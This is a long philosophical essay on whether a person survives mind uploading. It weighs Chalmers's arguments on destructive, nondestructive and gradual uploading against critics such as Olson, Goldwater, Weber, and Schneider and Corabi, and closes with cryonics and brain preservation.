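An optimist could instead reject the first premise and hold that DigiDave is Dave even in the nondestructive case. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so he must be Dave too. But two things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so BioDave would be DigiDave.

This is hard to accept once the two have led separate lives for even an hour. BioDave may be hungry while DigiDave is not, and if they were the same person, that person would be both hungry and not hungry at the same time. An optimist could reply that Dave is hungry in one place and not in another, as a road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. But the two Daves do not share thoughts, so if someone tells DigiDave a secret, BioDave still does not know it.

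Walker tries to keep the appeal of this reply by using the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty tokens of a single type. Similarly, *Hamlet* is one play with many copies, and it survives although Shakespeare's own manuscript is lost.

Walker thinks that "same person" is ambiguous in the same way. He accepts that a token of a person lasts only as long as the body does, while the type lasts as long as something has the right psychology. BioDave is then the same type and token as Dave, while DigiDave is only the same type. This explains why BioDave seems to have the better claim to be Dave, and why two simultaneous uploads are no problem. It also explains why someone might refuse teletransportation when it saves only three weeks in a spaceship, but accept a replica to avoid a stroke. Either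 choice would mean losing their token, which is a real loss, but only avoiding the stroke would make up for it.

Chalmers's twin is also a token of the same type, which creates a difficulty for Walker's account. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, the type survives, yet Chalmers thinks this is much worse than living. Walker could say that it is worse because the token is lost. But a person who undergoes destructive uploading also loses their token, and could fairly ask whether uploading offers them more than the twin already offers Chalmers. Walker's account describes the choice clearly but doesn't show that someone who chooses uploading should expect to wake up.

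### Persons as abstract objects

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021), the philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues that anyone who believes in uploading must also believe that a mind is like information. He compares uploading a mind to faxing a letter. A fax machine scans a sheet of paper and sends instructions for printing another one, so the information reaches the other end but the paper stays behind. If a mind is like the paper, a scanner can only produce a facsimile of it.

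Goldwater illustrates the difference with works of art. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be content if other copies remain, because any copy preserves the novel, but a copy of a painting does not preserve the painting. He explains that a novel is an abstract object, which can exist in many places at once, while a painting is a concrete particular. He concludes that if people can be uploaded, one person could have as many instances as a book has copies, and DigiDave would have as good a claim to be Dave as BioDave.

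Goldwater does not say whether people really are abstract. His claim is conditional, and he directs it partly against psychological theorists, who may think their view allows uploading. Locke's story of a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body, taking the prince's memories with it, describes something like posting a letter. Goldwater thinks such stories do not support the idea that a person could travel as data. He also denies that replacing neurons one at a time is uploading, since replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not faxing it.

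Olson finds the idea that people are patterns "impossible to take seriously". He argues that a pattern is a universal, something many objects can share, as flowers can share a colour. People think and fall asleep, which a universal such as a colour does not do. A human body also has countless patterns, including the arrangement of its limbs and the movement of food through its gut, and Olson sees no way to tell which of them would be the person.

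Olson has a further objection to the view that copying a person's psychology is enough to bring the person back. Suppose someone had scanned Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain in detail shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to answer questions about his work, so that the man himself is spared the interrogation. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract visitors. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. Olson thinks there must be a difference between a person and a copy, but the view he is criticizing allows none.

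Goldwater answers some of these worries. An author can revise a novel itself, not just one copy of it, so some abstract objects can change. If a person is abstract, their body can do the running and thinking for them, just as a follower of Descartes might say "I run fast" while believing that only the body runs. To the worry about which pattern is the person, Goldwater replies that material objects raise the same problem, because it is equally unclear exactly which atoms belong to a human body.

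The reply about revision does not help much with BioDave and DigiDave. If two editors revise the same novel in different ways, they produce two versions and, after enough changes, two novels. The two Daves likewise begin to differ as soon as they wake. If the abstract Dave includes only what they still have in common, he knows nothing of what either has done since. Otherwise, there are now two abstract persons, and we still have to ask which one is Dave.

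### Fission and relation R

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat nondestructive uploading as fission, in which one person is continued by two later people. In the usual example, surgeons put each hemisphere of a patient's brain into a new body, and both hemispheres go on working, with many of the patient's characteristics. The two resulting people cannot both be identical to the patient, since they are not identical to each other, and there is no good reason to identify the patient with one rather than the other. But it would be strange to say that the patient had died. A person can survive the removal of one hemisphere, so the patient would have survived if the surgeons had thrown away either half.

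Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. Each of the two people is connected to the patient by what Parfit called relation R, which consists of psychological links such as memory, intention and character. Chalmers suggests that we might call this relation survival. On this approach, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, although he may be identical to neither.

An optimist who takes this line can accept the first premise, that DigiDave is not identical to Dave after nondestructive uploading, but hold that this is no worse than what happens to the patient, who survives twice. Relation R also avoids the objection about outside matters, because whether it holds between Dave and DigiDave depends only on the two of them and the scan, and destroying the original brain changes none of these. So if Dave survives as DigiDave while his brain is intact, he also survives as DigiDave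 when it is gone. The pessimist's second premise rests on the thought that the fate of the original should make no difference, and that thought now supports uploading.

A pessimist can object that the two cases are not alike. Each person after fission has half of the patient's living brain, and neither has a better claim to be the patient. BioDave has all of Dave's brain and DigiDave has none of it. Someone who thinks the brain matters can therefore agree that the patient survives as both people and still deny that Dave survives as DigiDave. The fission reply persuades only those who already think psychological links are enough for survival, whatever carries them.

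The idea that identity matters is also hard to give up. The night before a nondestructive upload, Dave might wonder whether he will wake up to the clinic ceiling or a simulated room. On this reply, he can say that one continuer will see the ceiling and another will see the room. He may feel that this leaves out what he wanted to know, but if deflationists are right that there are no deep facts about survival, there is nothing more to know.

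In his 2012 reply, Chalmers considers an upload that slowly divides into two independent systems while the person is awake. He says the most natural view may be that people in such cases survive in a sense that falls short of identity but provides much of what they care about in identity. He adds that uploading does not seem to create any difficulties here beyond those that fission already creates without computers.

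### Branching identity

Michael Cerullo thinks Parfit gives up too much. On Cerullo's theory of branching identity, a person's consciousness continues in both branches, and each is the original person in the sense that matters to someone going to sleep before an upload. Roughly, he holds that consciousness continues in a later being that has at least half of the original's psychological structure. He bases this threshold on brain surgery, since people remain themselves after losing a hemisphere.

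Cerullo draws part of his evidence from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In some tests the two halves behave like separate minds. He thinks that each is continuous with the person before the operation, and that philosophers have ruled this out only by assuming that identity cannot branch.

Cerullo also adapts the dancing qualia argument. Suppose that tiny machines can take over from Dave's neurons and hand control back within about 30 milliseconds, which is shorter than the briefest conscious experience. Suppose too that only the biological brain preserves Dave's identity. Then one conscious subject would end and another begin in the middle of a single experience. Cerullo thinks the new subject would realize that it had not lived through the previous few seconds, but could not say so, because the machines do exactly what the neurons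 did.

This is less convincing than the original dancing qualia argument. There, a switch turns red into blue, and the person fails to notice that their experience has changed. Replacing one subject with another need not change the experience at all. Cerullo assumes that the machines preserve every conscious state, including the feeling of having been there a moment ago, so the new subject would have nothing to notice. The case is strange, but it does not involve the blatant error that made dancing qualia so hard to believe.

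The theory also faces the problem of the hungry and the well-fed Dave. Cerullo answers that numerical identity is the wrong notion for consciousness, because by definition one thing cannot be numerically identical to two. Once he drops it, his relation begins to resemble Parfit's, and a critic has argued that branching identity is poorly justified and makes no better sense of these cases than Parfit did. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, later published a defence of the theory against the common view that the person's stream of consciousness stays in their own body while a new one begins in the upload.

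### The rights of a copy and the value of a life

If Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, it is no longer obvious why BioDave should keep the house. Chalmers calls the question uncomfortable and does not answer it. A court could divide Dave's savings but not his marriage, and his wife would have her own view of who her husband was. The intuition that BioDave has the stronger rights was also part of the case that he alone is Dave. An optimist who accepts fission has to explain that intuition differently, perhaps by the fact that BioDave can carry on Dave's life with less disruption to other people.

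Walker imagines that McCoy hates Hatfield and believes that he himself would survive replication. If the law held that a person dies with their body, McCoy could murder Hatfield, step into a replicator and emerge as a legally new person who had committed no crime. Walker thinks this gives society some reason to adopt a psychological standard of identity. But this only concerns which rule is useful, and he does not defend the assumption that usefulness can settle a question in metaphysics. A legislature could also make replicas liable for their originals' crimes without deciding whether they were the same people. In a later paper, *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, Walker uses types and tokens to handle puzzles about legal and moral responsibility when a person branches.

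The AI researcher Marcus Hutter contributed *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) to the symposium on Chalmers's article. He predicts that copying a virtual being will be as cheap as copying software is now, unless laws or technical protections prevent it, and that virtual life will become far more varied as a result. He also expects individual lives to lose value. He argues that society values life partly because people are expensive to produce and raise, and that evolution has favoured creatures that value their own lives. Players care less about dying in a game, he notes, because they can start again. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him can do the same research almost for free.

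Hutter asks why someone should avoid a dangerous but enjoyable activity if the worst outcome is having to activate yesterday's backup. He suggests that if AIs are plentiful or have backups, it may become acceptable to freeze, duplicate, slow down, experiment on or even kill them at will.

Restoring a person from a backup saves them only if the optimistic view is right. If they survive as yesterday's copy, they lose one day in a fatal accident. If they do not, they die, and someone with most of their memories takes over their life. Hutter, who holds a functionalist theory of identity, is confident that both slow and fast uploading preserve the person. He says he essentially agrees with Chalmers's assessments, but Chalmers is much less sure about fast uploading.

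Even an optimist need not accept that lives would be worth less if they were easy to create. Hutter's argument explains why people might stop caring about copies, and he offers it mainly as a prediction. A conscious upload with its own plans and friendships would lose them if someone deleted it, however easily a technician could start another. A backup limits the loss only if it is recent. If DigiDave has been running for ten years and the last backup dates from his first day, deleting him destroys ten years of his life.

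### Why Chalmers would hesitate

Chalmers has more sympathy for psychological theories than for biological ones, but he finds the questions very puzzling and says he has no settled view. He is therefore "genuinely unsure" whether a person survives destructive uploading. He is most inclined to think so, but his doubts would make him hesitate before undergoing it.

His hesitation is reasonable even for someone who thinks the optimists are probably right. If a healthy person uploads destructively and is wrong about identity, they die, and the upload will not reveal the mistake, because it will remember going into the clinic and say that the procedure worked. The same odds look much better to a person who is about to die anyway.

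## Gradual uploading and the continuing stream of consciousness

Chalmers has doubts about destructive uploading partly because, in the nondestructive case, the original, BioDave, is still alive when the upload wakes and has a better claim to be Dave. His argument for the optimistic view starts from gradual uploading, in which surgeons replace Dave's brain so slowly that at every moment there is only one candidate for being Dave, and he is awake and talking.

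### One per cent a month

Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the tissue did. A month later they replace another 1%, and after 100 months none of the original brain is left. Chalmers assumes that this kind of replacement preserves consciousness, so Dave has the same sort of conscious states throughout. Let Daveₙ be the system after n months, with Dave₀ as Dave before the first operation. The argument runs:

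1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If for every n below 100 Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ, then Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The conditional in the second line follows from the transitivity of identity: if a = b and b = c, then a = c. If Dave₀ is Dave₁ and Dave₁ is Dave₂, then Dave₀ is Dave₂. If Dave₂ is also Dave₃, then Dave₀ is Dave₃, and 99 such inferences lead to the conclusion that Dave₀ is Dave₁₀₀. This reasoning doesn't depend on any facts about brains or chips, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to either hold that Dave fails to survive at least one of the months or stop describing his survival as identity.

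It is hard to see how changing 1% of a system could turn one person into another. The surgeons could also replace a thousandth at a time, or a single neuron. A critic who still thinks that Dave stops existing at some point in the process must say that replacing one neuron can in effect kill a person. Chalmers adds that, if so, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing us without our knowing it.

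The monthly steps are equal only if the chips count as parts of Dave. A critic might think that a person lasts only as long as their living brain does. The first operation removes a hundredth of that brain, the fifty-first removes a fiftieth of what remains, and the last removes all that is left. The critic can agree that losing a hundredth is harmless, since people survive strokes that destroy more, and still deny that Dave survives losing everything. Smaller steps don't refute her view, but they make it harder to defend. A single living neuron in a head full of silicon is hardly a living brain, so she will want to say that Dave died earlier, but any particular month looks arbitrary.

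### Survival by degrees

That difficulty is typical of a sorites argument, and Chalmers acknowledges that his is one. In the argument about consciousness, he had a separate reason to reject the intermediate cases, because Joe would be badly wrong about his own experience. Nobody in Dave's series is wrong about his experience, so Chalmers needs a different reason here.

A critic could say that identity is sometimes indeterminate and that there is no fact about whether Dave₅₀ is Dave. Or the critic could replace identity with survival that comes in degrees, so that each Daveₙ survives to a large degree as Daveₙ₊₁ and to a smaller degree as later systems. This blocks the argument because a high degree of survival, unlike identity, need not carry through a chain of steps. In a row of a hundred paint samples, each may be almost indistinguishable from the next while the last looks nothing like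 the first.

Suppose each operation preserves survival to degree 0.99 and the degrees multiply. Dave then survives as Dave₅₀ to degree 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and as Dave₁₀₀ to degree 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Taking smaller steps makes almost no difference, since a million operations that each preserve survival to degree 0.999999 would also leave about 0.37. On this account, Dave mostly fails to survive the whole process, although no single operation kills him.

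However, multiplying the degrees of survival is a guess. It gives Dave a degree of more than a third after his whole brain has been replaced. If the degree were instead the fraction of the original brain still in place, it would fall to zero in the last month. To choose between these rules, we would need to know what Dave loses in each operation. The circuits preserve his memories, character and experience, so he loses only matter, or living tissue.

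If gradual uploading threatens survival because the brain loses its original matter, Chalmers has a good answer. Our brains replace their matter over the years anyway, so if replacement is gradually killing Dave, it may be gradually killing everyone. If ordinary metabolism replaced 1% of the brain's matter each month (a made-up rate), and each month preserved survival to degree 0.99, the same arithmetic would apply to ageing. A critic would have to accept that a woman of sixty had survived from the age of ten only to degree 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002. On that view, gradual uploading is no worse than growing old. This is close to Chalmers's own claim that insofar as we ordinarily survive over many years, we could survive gradual uploading too.

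The answer works less well against someone who thinks living tissue matters. Metabolism swaps molecules inside a cell that stays alive, while the surgeons replace the cell with something that was never alive. A critic can say that only the second kind of replacement threatens Dave's survival. She then has to explain why living neurons matter to his survival when the argument assumes that they make no difference to his consciousness. A biological theorist may think she can, since she holds that a person is a living thing. The 100-month argument therefore does not refute her theory, but it commits her to saying that Dave dies at no particular date and with no change in what his life is like.

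As he did with consciousness, Chalmers predicts that familiarity with gradual uploading would persuade most people that their friends survive it, and that the belief that it had killed them would come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But here too, the uploaded friends would say the same things whether or not they had survived.

### An unbroken stream of consciousness

Nothing in the argument seems to require 100 months. If surgeons replaced Dave's neurons one at a time over several hours, Chalmers finds it hard to see why that should differ in principle from doing it over years. To make the best case for gradual uploading, he supposes that Dave stays conscious throughout, and argues in four steps:

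1. Replacing one neuron or a small group does not disrupt consciousness, so Dave's consciousness is continuous from moment to moment.
2. If it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout the process.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness throughout.
4. If there is a single stream throughout, the original person survives throughout.

If Dave listens to a symphony during the surgery, he hears each note as following the one before. Anyone who thinks Dave dies during the performance has to place his death between two notes, even though whoever hears the later note also seems to have just heard the earlier one. Chalmers says a critic could deny any of the four steps, but each denial is uncomfortable. He calls continuity of consciousness an "extremely strong basis" for saying that a person continues, especially when other kinds of psychological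 continuity accompany it.

The claim that small replacements leave consciousness undisturbed depends on the earlier arguments about fading and dancing qualia, and anyone who rejected those will stop there. For everyone else, the passage from moments to a single stream is close to a matter of definition. A stream in this sense is a series of experiences, each of which runs into the next, as each stretch of a river runs into the next. (If continuity meant a direct link between the first experience and the last, the second step would be another sorites, and a false one, because nobody's experience at noon runs directly into their experience at midnight.)

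The weakest step is the last, which moves from a single stream to a single person. Chalmers gives a reason to doubt it in his 2012 reply, where he says it is not obviously inconceivable that one stream could have different subjects at its start and finish, for instance if nonphysical selves could swap in and out of it. To describe such cases, he introduces "q-continuity", which joins experiences as in an ordinary stream but leaves open whether they belong to the same subject. He models it on Parfit's q-memory, which is like memory except that the remembered experience may have been somebody else's. If a stream is defined by q-continuity, it is not true by definition that whoever has the stream at the start still has it at the end.

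Chalmers can defend that claim as the best guide we have, a view that the philosopher Barry Dainton has worked out in detail. Someone who rejects it only because a swap is conceivable will have trouble trusting that they survive an ordinary afternoon, since a swap is just as conceivable then. A biological theorist has a better reason to reject it, because she thinks we survive an afternoon by remaining the same organism, which gradual uploading does not preserve.

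The stream argument says that an unbroken stream of consciousness is sufficient for survival, not that it is necessary. Dreamless sleep interrupts the stream, and almost everyone believes that they survive the night. So a pessimist cannot use the argument to conclude that destructive uploading kills Dave because it breaks his stream. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, disputes this kind of reasoning against scanning and copying. Its proponents would have to explain how a sleeper survives the night, and the obvious explanation is that the brain stays alive. But then their argument would depend on the brain and would not need to mention the stream.

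### From 100 months to an instant

After hours come minutes and then seconds. To replace all 86 billion neurons, the surgeons, or more plausibly a swarm of tiny devices, would have to work at these rates:

| Time for the whole brain | Neurons replaced per second | Time for each 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | About 330 | One month |
| 10 hours | About 2.4 million | 6 minutes |
| 1 minute | About 1.4 billion | 0.6 seconds |
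| 1 second | 86 billion | 10 milliseconds |

At the limit, the devices replace the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading. Chalmers turns this into an argument for optimism about it:

1. Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading, he survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.
3. Therefore Dave survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.

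Chalmers links gradual and instant uploading through the idea that speed alone should not decide whether a person survives. He admits that the argument from a continuing stream of consciousness becomes less secure at some speed, because the devices then replace such large chunks of the brain from one moment to the next. But he finds it hard to see why uploading over a few seconds should fail if uploading over a few minutes succeeds, or why instant uploading should fail if a few seconds is enough. The same reasoning applies to teletransportation, where one can imagine replacing a body's matter gradually and then ever faster.

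This conclusion contradicts the argument from BioDave, so, as Chalmers says, the two arguments cannot both be sound. But the contradiction arises only when the process speeds up, since one can consistently hold that Dave₁₀₀ is Dave and that DigiDave is not. Someone who finds both claims convincing needs a relevant difference between gradual and instant replacement, and an obvious candidate is the stream of consciousness that continues through the gradual kind.

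Every gradual procedure, however fast, passes through stages at which Dave is part brain and part silicon, but instant replacement does not. A property that every member of a series has may be missing at its limit. For example, the numbers 1, ½, ¼ and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. A pessimist can therefore hold that Dave survives any gradual procedure but not instant replacement, without having to say how many seconds a procedure must last.

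Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate systems play a vital role in passing identity from the brain to the silicon. He compares the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the old ones is left. It is natural to say that the result is the same ship with new planks, and Chalmers thinks this remains plausible if the work takes days or even minutes. If the shipwrights instead built a duplicate from scratch, they would arguably have made a new ship.

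He doubts the comparison because the question about the ship seems to be partly about words. If the harbour master and the insurer disagree about whether it is the same ship, they can settle it by agreeing on a rule. Dave cannot settle by agreement whether he will be alive next week, or at least it does not feel as though he can. This doubt weakens the pessimist's case, but also the optimist's, since we find it natural to say that Dave survives each month's operation partly because we already think this way about ships and cars.

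### Whether the speed of replacement matters

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, tries to show that the difference between gradual and sudden replacement is more than a habit of speech. He defends the view that people can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Olson had doubted whether anyone held this view, but Weber suggests that Chalmers may be sympathetic to it.

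He is answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argued in 2016 that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. In Weber's reconstruction, they compare each procedure with instant replacement. They first imagine a scan-and-copy procedure that builds an artificial brain physically identical to the one instant replacement would leave, except in location. They then imagine a series of ever faster replacements, beginning at 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days. If speed mattered, either there would be an exact rate at which the person died, or survival would decline smoothly from full to none as the rate increased. They find neither believable.

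Weber points out that many irrelevant differences can add up to a relevant one, so having no relevant difference between each step and the next does not guarantee that there is none between the first and the last. He also thinks that Wiley and Koene's assumption proves too much, since if the rate of replacement never mattered, it would not matter for trees or cars either. A tree that loses its leaves in autumn and grows new ones in spring is still the same tree. But if something destroyed and replaced all its cells in an instant, nearly everyone would say that the result was a new tree.

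Wiley and Koene suspect that such judgements reflect only the pace at which humans happen to see things. Weber answers that the rate of replacement is only a sign of something deeper, immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later states through links inside the thing itself. For example, a ball is red now because it was red a minute ago. When a painter makes the ball red, the causation is not immanent, because one thing acts on another. Weber asks us to imagine that one of Michelangelo's statues has crumbled and that someone puts all the original matter back in exactly the same arrangement. He thinks the result would be a replica, because too little immanent causation connects the old statue to the new one. Gradual replacement involves a great deal of immanent causation, while sudden replacement involves little or none.

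The table above shows roughly where the change would come in a brain. A neuron takes some milliseconds to affect its neighbours. If the process takes ten hours, each new chip exchanges signals with the surviving neurons many times before most of them are gone, so what the mixed brain does next depends mainly on what it was already doing. If the process takes one second, each 1% is replaced in about the time a signal takes to cross a few connections. If it takes a millisecond, the last neurons are gone before the first chips could have influenced them, and the mixed stages hardly count as working systems. This scale depends on how fast brains work, not on how fast people observe them, so it partly answers the complaint about the human point of view.

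The boundary is still blurred, because immanent causation comes in degrees. Anyone who relies on it will probably have to say that at some speeds there is no clear fact about whether Dave survives, or that he survives only partly. Chalmers finds such answers counterintuitive in the 100-month case. They are easier to accept here, because the only doubtful cases are a narrow range of very fast procedures, unlike anything in an ordinary person's life.

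It is harder to explain why the causal route should matter so much to a person. Even in gradual replacement, each chip gets its settings from a device that has studied the neuron it replaces, so every part of Dave₁₀₀ began as a copy. Only the activity of the whole brain continues inside the skull from stage to stage. A psychological theorist can ask why Dave should care whether his memories reach the silicon that way or through a scanner, as long as they arrive intact and are caused by what happened to him. Weber thinks it plausible that immanent causation matters for persons because it matters for ordinary objects. Weber is still arguing from ships to people, but gives a better account of what the ship has that a duplicate lacks.

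### The objection that people cannot jump through space

The symposium's most direct attack on gradual uploading came from Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*. They doubt that anyone can survive uploading of either kind. They begin with general theories about objects, such as whether a thing is an underlying bearer of properties or only a bundle of them, and whether it is wholly present at each moment or extends through time as a road extends through space. Chalmers replies that he has no firm views on these questions and suspects that some have no determinate answers. He sets the questions aside because, as Schneider and Corabi say, their central arguments do not depend on the answers.

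Schneider and Corabi object to destructive uploading because it would make a person jump from one place to another. Dave might be in Australia in a biological body at one moment and in the United States as an upload at the next, without passing through the places in between. They hold that objects do not behave like this, at least if they are substances, things that exist in their own right and bear properties.

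Chalmers answers with the example of Yale University, which he says moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. He does not know exactly how the move happened, but it is easy to imagine that someone issued a decree and the university was immediately in New Haven, without ever having been in between. One can also imagine that it existed briefly in both towns, or for a while in neither. Universities are objects, so objects can jump from one place to another. An electronic database can also move this way, when it is copied to a new place and the original is destroyed.

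These examples refute the rule that no object ever jumps, but they are weaker evidence that a person could. A decree can move a university because its location depends partly on official decisions and the law, but no decree could move Dave out of Australia. The database is information, so any accurate copy will do, and the example supports Chalmers only if the same is true of a person. Goldwater sets this condition for uploading in general, and the optimist has yet to show that people meet it.

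Chalmers expects Schneider and Corabi to say that people differ from universities, perhaps because people are fundamental, meaning not made of anything simpler. But Schneider and Corabi say that their arguments should hold for materialists, who think that people are made of ordinary matter and are no more fundamental than universities. If people were fundamental and nonphysical, there would be little reason to expect them to obey the same rules of motion as physical things.

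Schneider and Corabi could find the difference in biology instead. Living animals move along continuous paths, and if Dave is an animal, he cannot be in the United States unless the animal went there. But then the upload is someone else because Dave is an animal and the upload is not, rather than because of the jump. This would be just as true if the computer stood beside his bed.

### The objection that gradual uploading has the same jump

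Schneider and Corabi extend the objection to gradual uploading. They describe a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and "the isomorph is born", and they think the person would have to jump into the machine at that moment.

Chalmers suspects they have the wrong procedure in mind. Gradual uploading as he describes it has no such moment, because a functional isomorph of the original brain is present throughout. It begins entirely biological, becomes 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and ends entirely silicon. If the person changes location at all, the change happens one neuron at a time.

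The objection does apply to a different procedure that someone might loosely call gradual. Suppose a machine slowly scanned Dave's brain, destroying each part as it went, and started the copy only after it had stored all the results. Dave's mind would fail bit by bit as he lost more of his brain, and the machine would put the stored data together at a particular moment. This is destructive uploading done slowly, and spreading it over 100 months would not help him.

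In one version of nanotransfer, devices send the processing by radio to an outside computer. If Dave lies in Australia and the computer is in the United States, each neuron's work moves from one country to the other without gradually crossing the ocean. But each jump moves only a small part of the processing, and at the halfway point Dave's thinking takes place in both countries. Yale could have moved in a similar way, one department at a time. Schneider and Corabi might reply that a substance cannot be scattered like this, but that would be a new objection, and it would not apply to chips that stay in the skull.

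Even those chips are not in exactly the same positions as the neurons they replace. Weber reports that Wiley and Koene use this fact to argue that distance cannot matter at all. Replacement moves the brain's parts by microns and a transmitted scan may move them by light-years, but these differ only in degree, and it would be absurd if people survived only displacements of less than, say, 93.264 centimetres. Anyone who thinks a jump is fatal in itself has to say how large the jump must be. Someone who appeals to the intermediate systems avoids this problem, because they object to the missing stages, not the distance.

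### Uploading one person to two places

Schneider and Corabi also gave a formal argument that does not rely on jumping. One premise is that if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, that continuity can be duplicated in several locations. They support this premise with a scenario in which technicians gradually upload one person to two places. If the premise is true, continuity of consciousness cannot guarantee identity, since one person cannot be identical to two.

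Chalmers finds the premise much less obvious than they do. A scan can produce any number of copies, but each new part in a gradual upload has to work with the rest of Dave's brain as soon as it takes over. At the first stage, 99% of the brain is still biological, and it is unclear how it could work with two separate replacements for the missing 1%. If one of them is only a backup that receives signals and sends none back, it is not part of the working system. If both send the same signals back, so that either would have been enough by itself, Chalmers thinks it is most natural to count the brain and both replacements as a single system.

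Chalmers grants that a process of this second kind might eventually produce two independent systems, each with a sort of continuity with the original Dave, and treats that as another case of fission.

This reply defends gradual uploading against the charge that it faces a special problem, but it also limits what the stream argument can prove. If a stream can divide, the argument's last step establishes identity only when the stream does not divide. Suppose technicians give Dave two sets of chips and later separate them. Neither resulting person is strictly identical to Dave. If the technicians had installed only one set, the person at the end would have been Dave, although his thoughts and history might have been just the same. Identity would then depend on whether there was a second successor, which is the feature many people dislike in closest-continuer theories. Chalmers can avoid this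 by saying that survival matters and identity does not, but he then has to give up the conclusion that Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave, or at least stop treating it as the one that matters.

### The answer of 2014

The two philosophers replied to Chalmers in 2014, in the volume that reprinted his pages on uploading, and maintained their position. They concluded that there is considerable reason to be pessimistic about instant destructive uploading, and good reason to be pessimistic about gradual uploading because it raises exactly the same issues. They doubted that either procedure would preserve identity or produce a "continuation" of the original person.

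It is hard to accept that gradual uploading, as Chalmers describes it, raises exactly the same issues as instant uploading. Instant uploading has a moment when the brain stops and something elsewhere starts, while replacing neurons in place does not. A pessimist about both can still be right, but needs a reason that applies to both. The most promising one is the biological theory, which holds that a person is a brain or a living organism, since either procedure eventually leaves that behind or destroys it. Chalmers's examples of universities and databases were not meant to refute this theory.

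The pessimists' doubt about continuations goes further than the rest of their answer, because it would also rule out the fallback view that Dave survives in a sense weaker than identity. This doubt is hardest to maintain for Dave₁₀₀, who has Dave's memories and character, and a stream of experience that runs back without a gap to the morning of the first operation. Many people would think that a patient with severe amnesia and a living brain continues the earlier person, despite having far less in common with them. To deny that Dave₁₀₀ continues Dave in any sense, a pessimist has to hold that the amnesiac's surviving brain tissue counts for more than everything the two Daves share.

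## Preserved brains and people rebuilt from records

Chalmers says he would happily upload gradually if his biological body became too slow for the world around him, but gradual uploading may not exist in his lifetime, and perhaps no adequate form of uploading will. He therefore considers two ways people alive now might still reach a world of superintelligent machines after they die. Technicians could preserve a person's brain until better technology arrives, or a superintelligence could rebuild the person's mind from the records they left.

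### Waking a preserved brain or copying it

Cryonics means cooling a person's brain to a very low temperature shortly after death and storing it, in the hope that someone can use it later. Chalmers admits that much of the information in a brain may disappear in death, and that nobody knows whether cryonics keeps enough to restart the brain or to build anything like a functional isomorph of it. But he hopes extraordinary technology might be possible after an intelligence explosion.

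If engineers could restart the brain itself, Chalmers finds it natural to compare the patient to someone waking from a long coma, who is the same person as before. The patient could then upload gradually, which is the form of uploading he trusts most. The comparison is imperfect because a cryonics patient's cells, unlike a coma patient's, do not stay alive. Someone who thinks a person is a living organism could say that the organism ended at death and the engineers made a new one from its remains.

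Engineers might instead scan the preserved brain and run an upload without restarting the original. Chalmers says that whether this counts as survival depends on one's view of ordinary destructive and nondestructive uploading. If the scanner cuts the brain into slices, the procedure is destructive uploading with a long delay. The delay doesn't seem to make survival less likely. If Dave can survive as a copy that starts one second after the scan, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive as one that starts a century later.

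Chalmers also considers a mixed case, in which engineers make several uploads with better and better scanners and finally restart the brain. Suppose they make one upload in 2080 and another in 2120, and wake the original in 2200. An optimist can treat this as fission, with Dave surviving as all three. A pessimist says that only the patient who wakes in 2200 is Dave. For a closest-continuer theorist, the 2080 upload seems to be Dave at first, because it is the only candidate who can think, but in 2200 a better candidate wakes up. The theorist must then say either that the upload stops being Dave after 120 years, or that it never was Dave because of something that happened 120 years later.

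These questions already matter to people who sign up for cryonics. Anyone with enough money can arrange to preserve their brain or whole body and leave instructions about what to do with it. Chalmers adds in 2014 that suitable insurance can also cover this. He thinks people's views about uploading may well affect what those instructions should be. An optimist might ask for an upload as soon as scanners are good enough, even if the scan destroys the brain. A pessimist would forbid that and wait to be woken, accepting the risk that the storage company fails in the meantime. Someone as unsure as Chalmers could permit only scans that leave the brain intact.

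The choice of preservation method matters too. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians treat the brain with a chemical fixative and then cool it. This preserves fine structure very well, but the fixative bonds the brain's molecules together and nobody knows how to undo that. The method suits people who would be content with an upload, but pessimists about uploading have a strong reason to refuse it.

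### What a stopped brain keeps

Preservation stops all activity in a brain, so it can save a person's memories only if they persist in the brain's structure. *Structural brain preservation* gives three reasons to think that long-term memory and personality do. Researchers have cryopreserved worms and slices of rabbit hippocampus (a region important for memory) without losing the features they associate with long-term memory. Surgeons sometimes cool patients deeply and stop their circulation, which temporarily stops brain activity, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. People whose hearts stopped from cold in avalanches have also recovered without necessarily losing either. Short-term memory probably depends on activity, so a revived person might not remember their last moments.

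The surgical patients also give Chalmers's coma comparison some support. Their brains stopped showing electrical activity, yet nobody thinks new people woke up in their place. But the surgeons cooled these brains rather than freezing them, and revived them soon afterwards.

An experiment on worms came closer to cryonics. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers vitrified them (cooled them into a glassy solid) and revived them. One of the paper's authors carried out the experiment, and no other group has replicated it. A worm's nervous system is also much smaller than a human brain.

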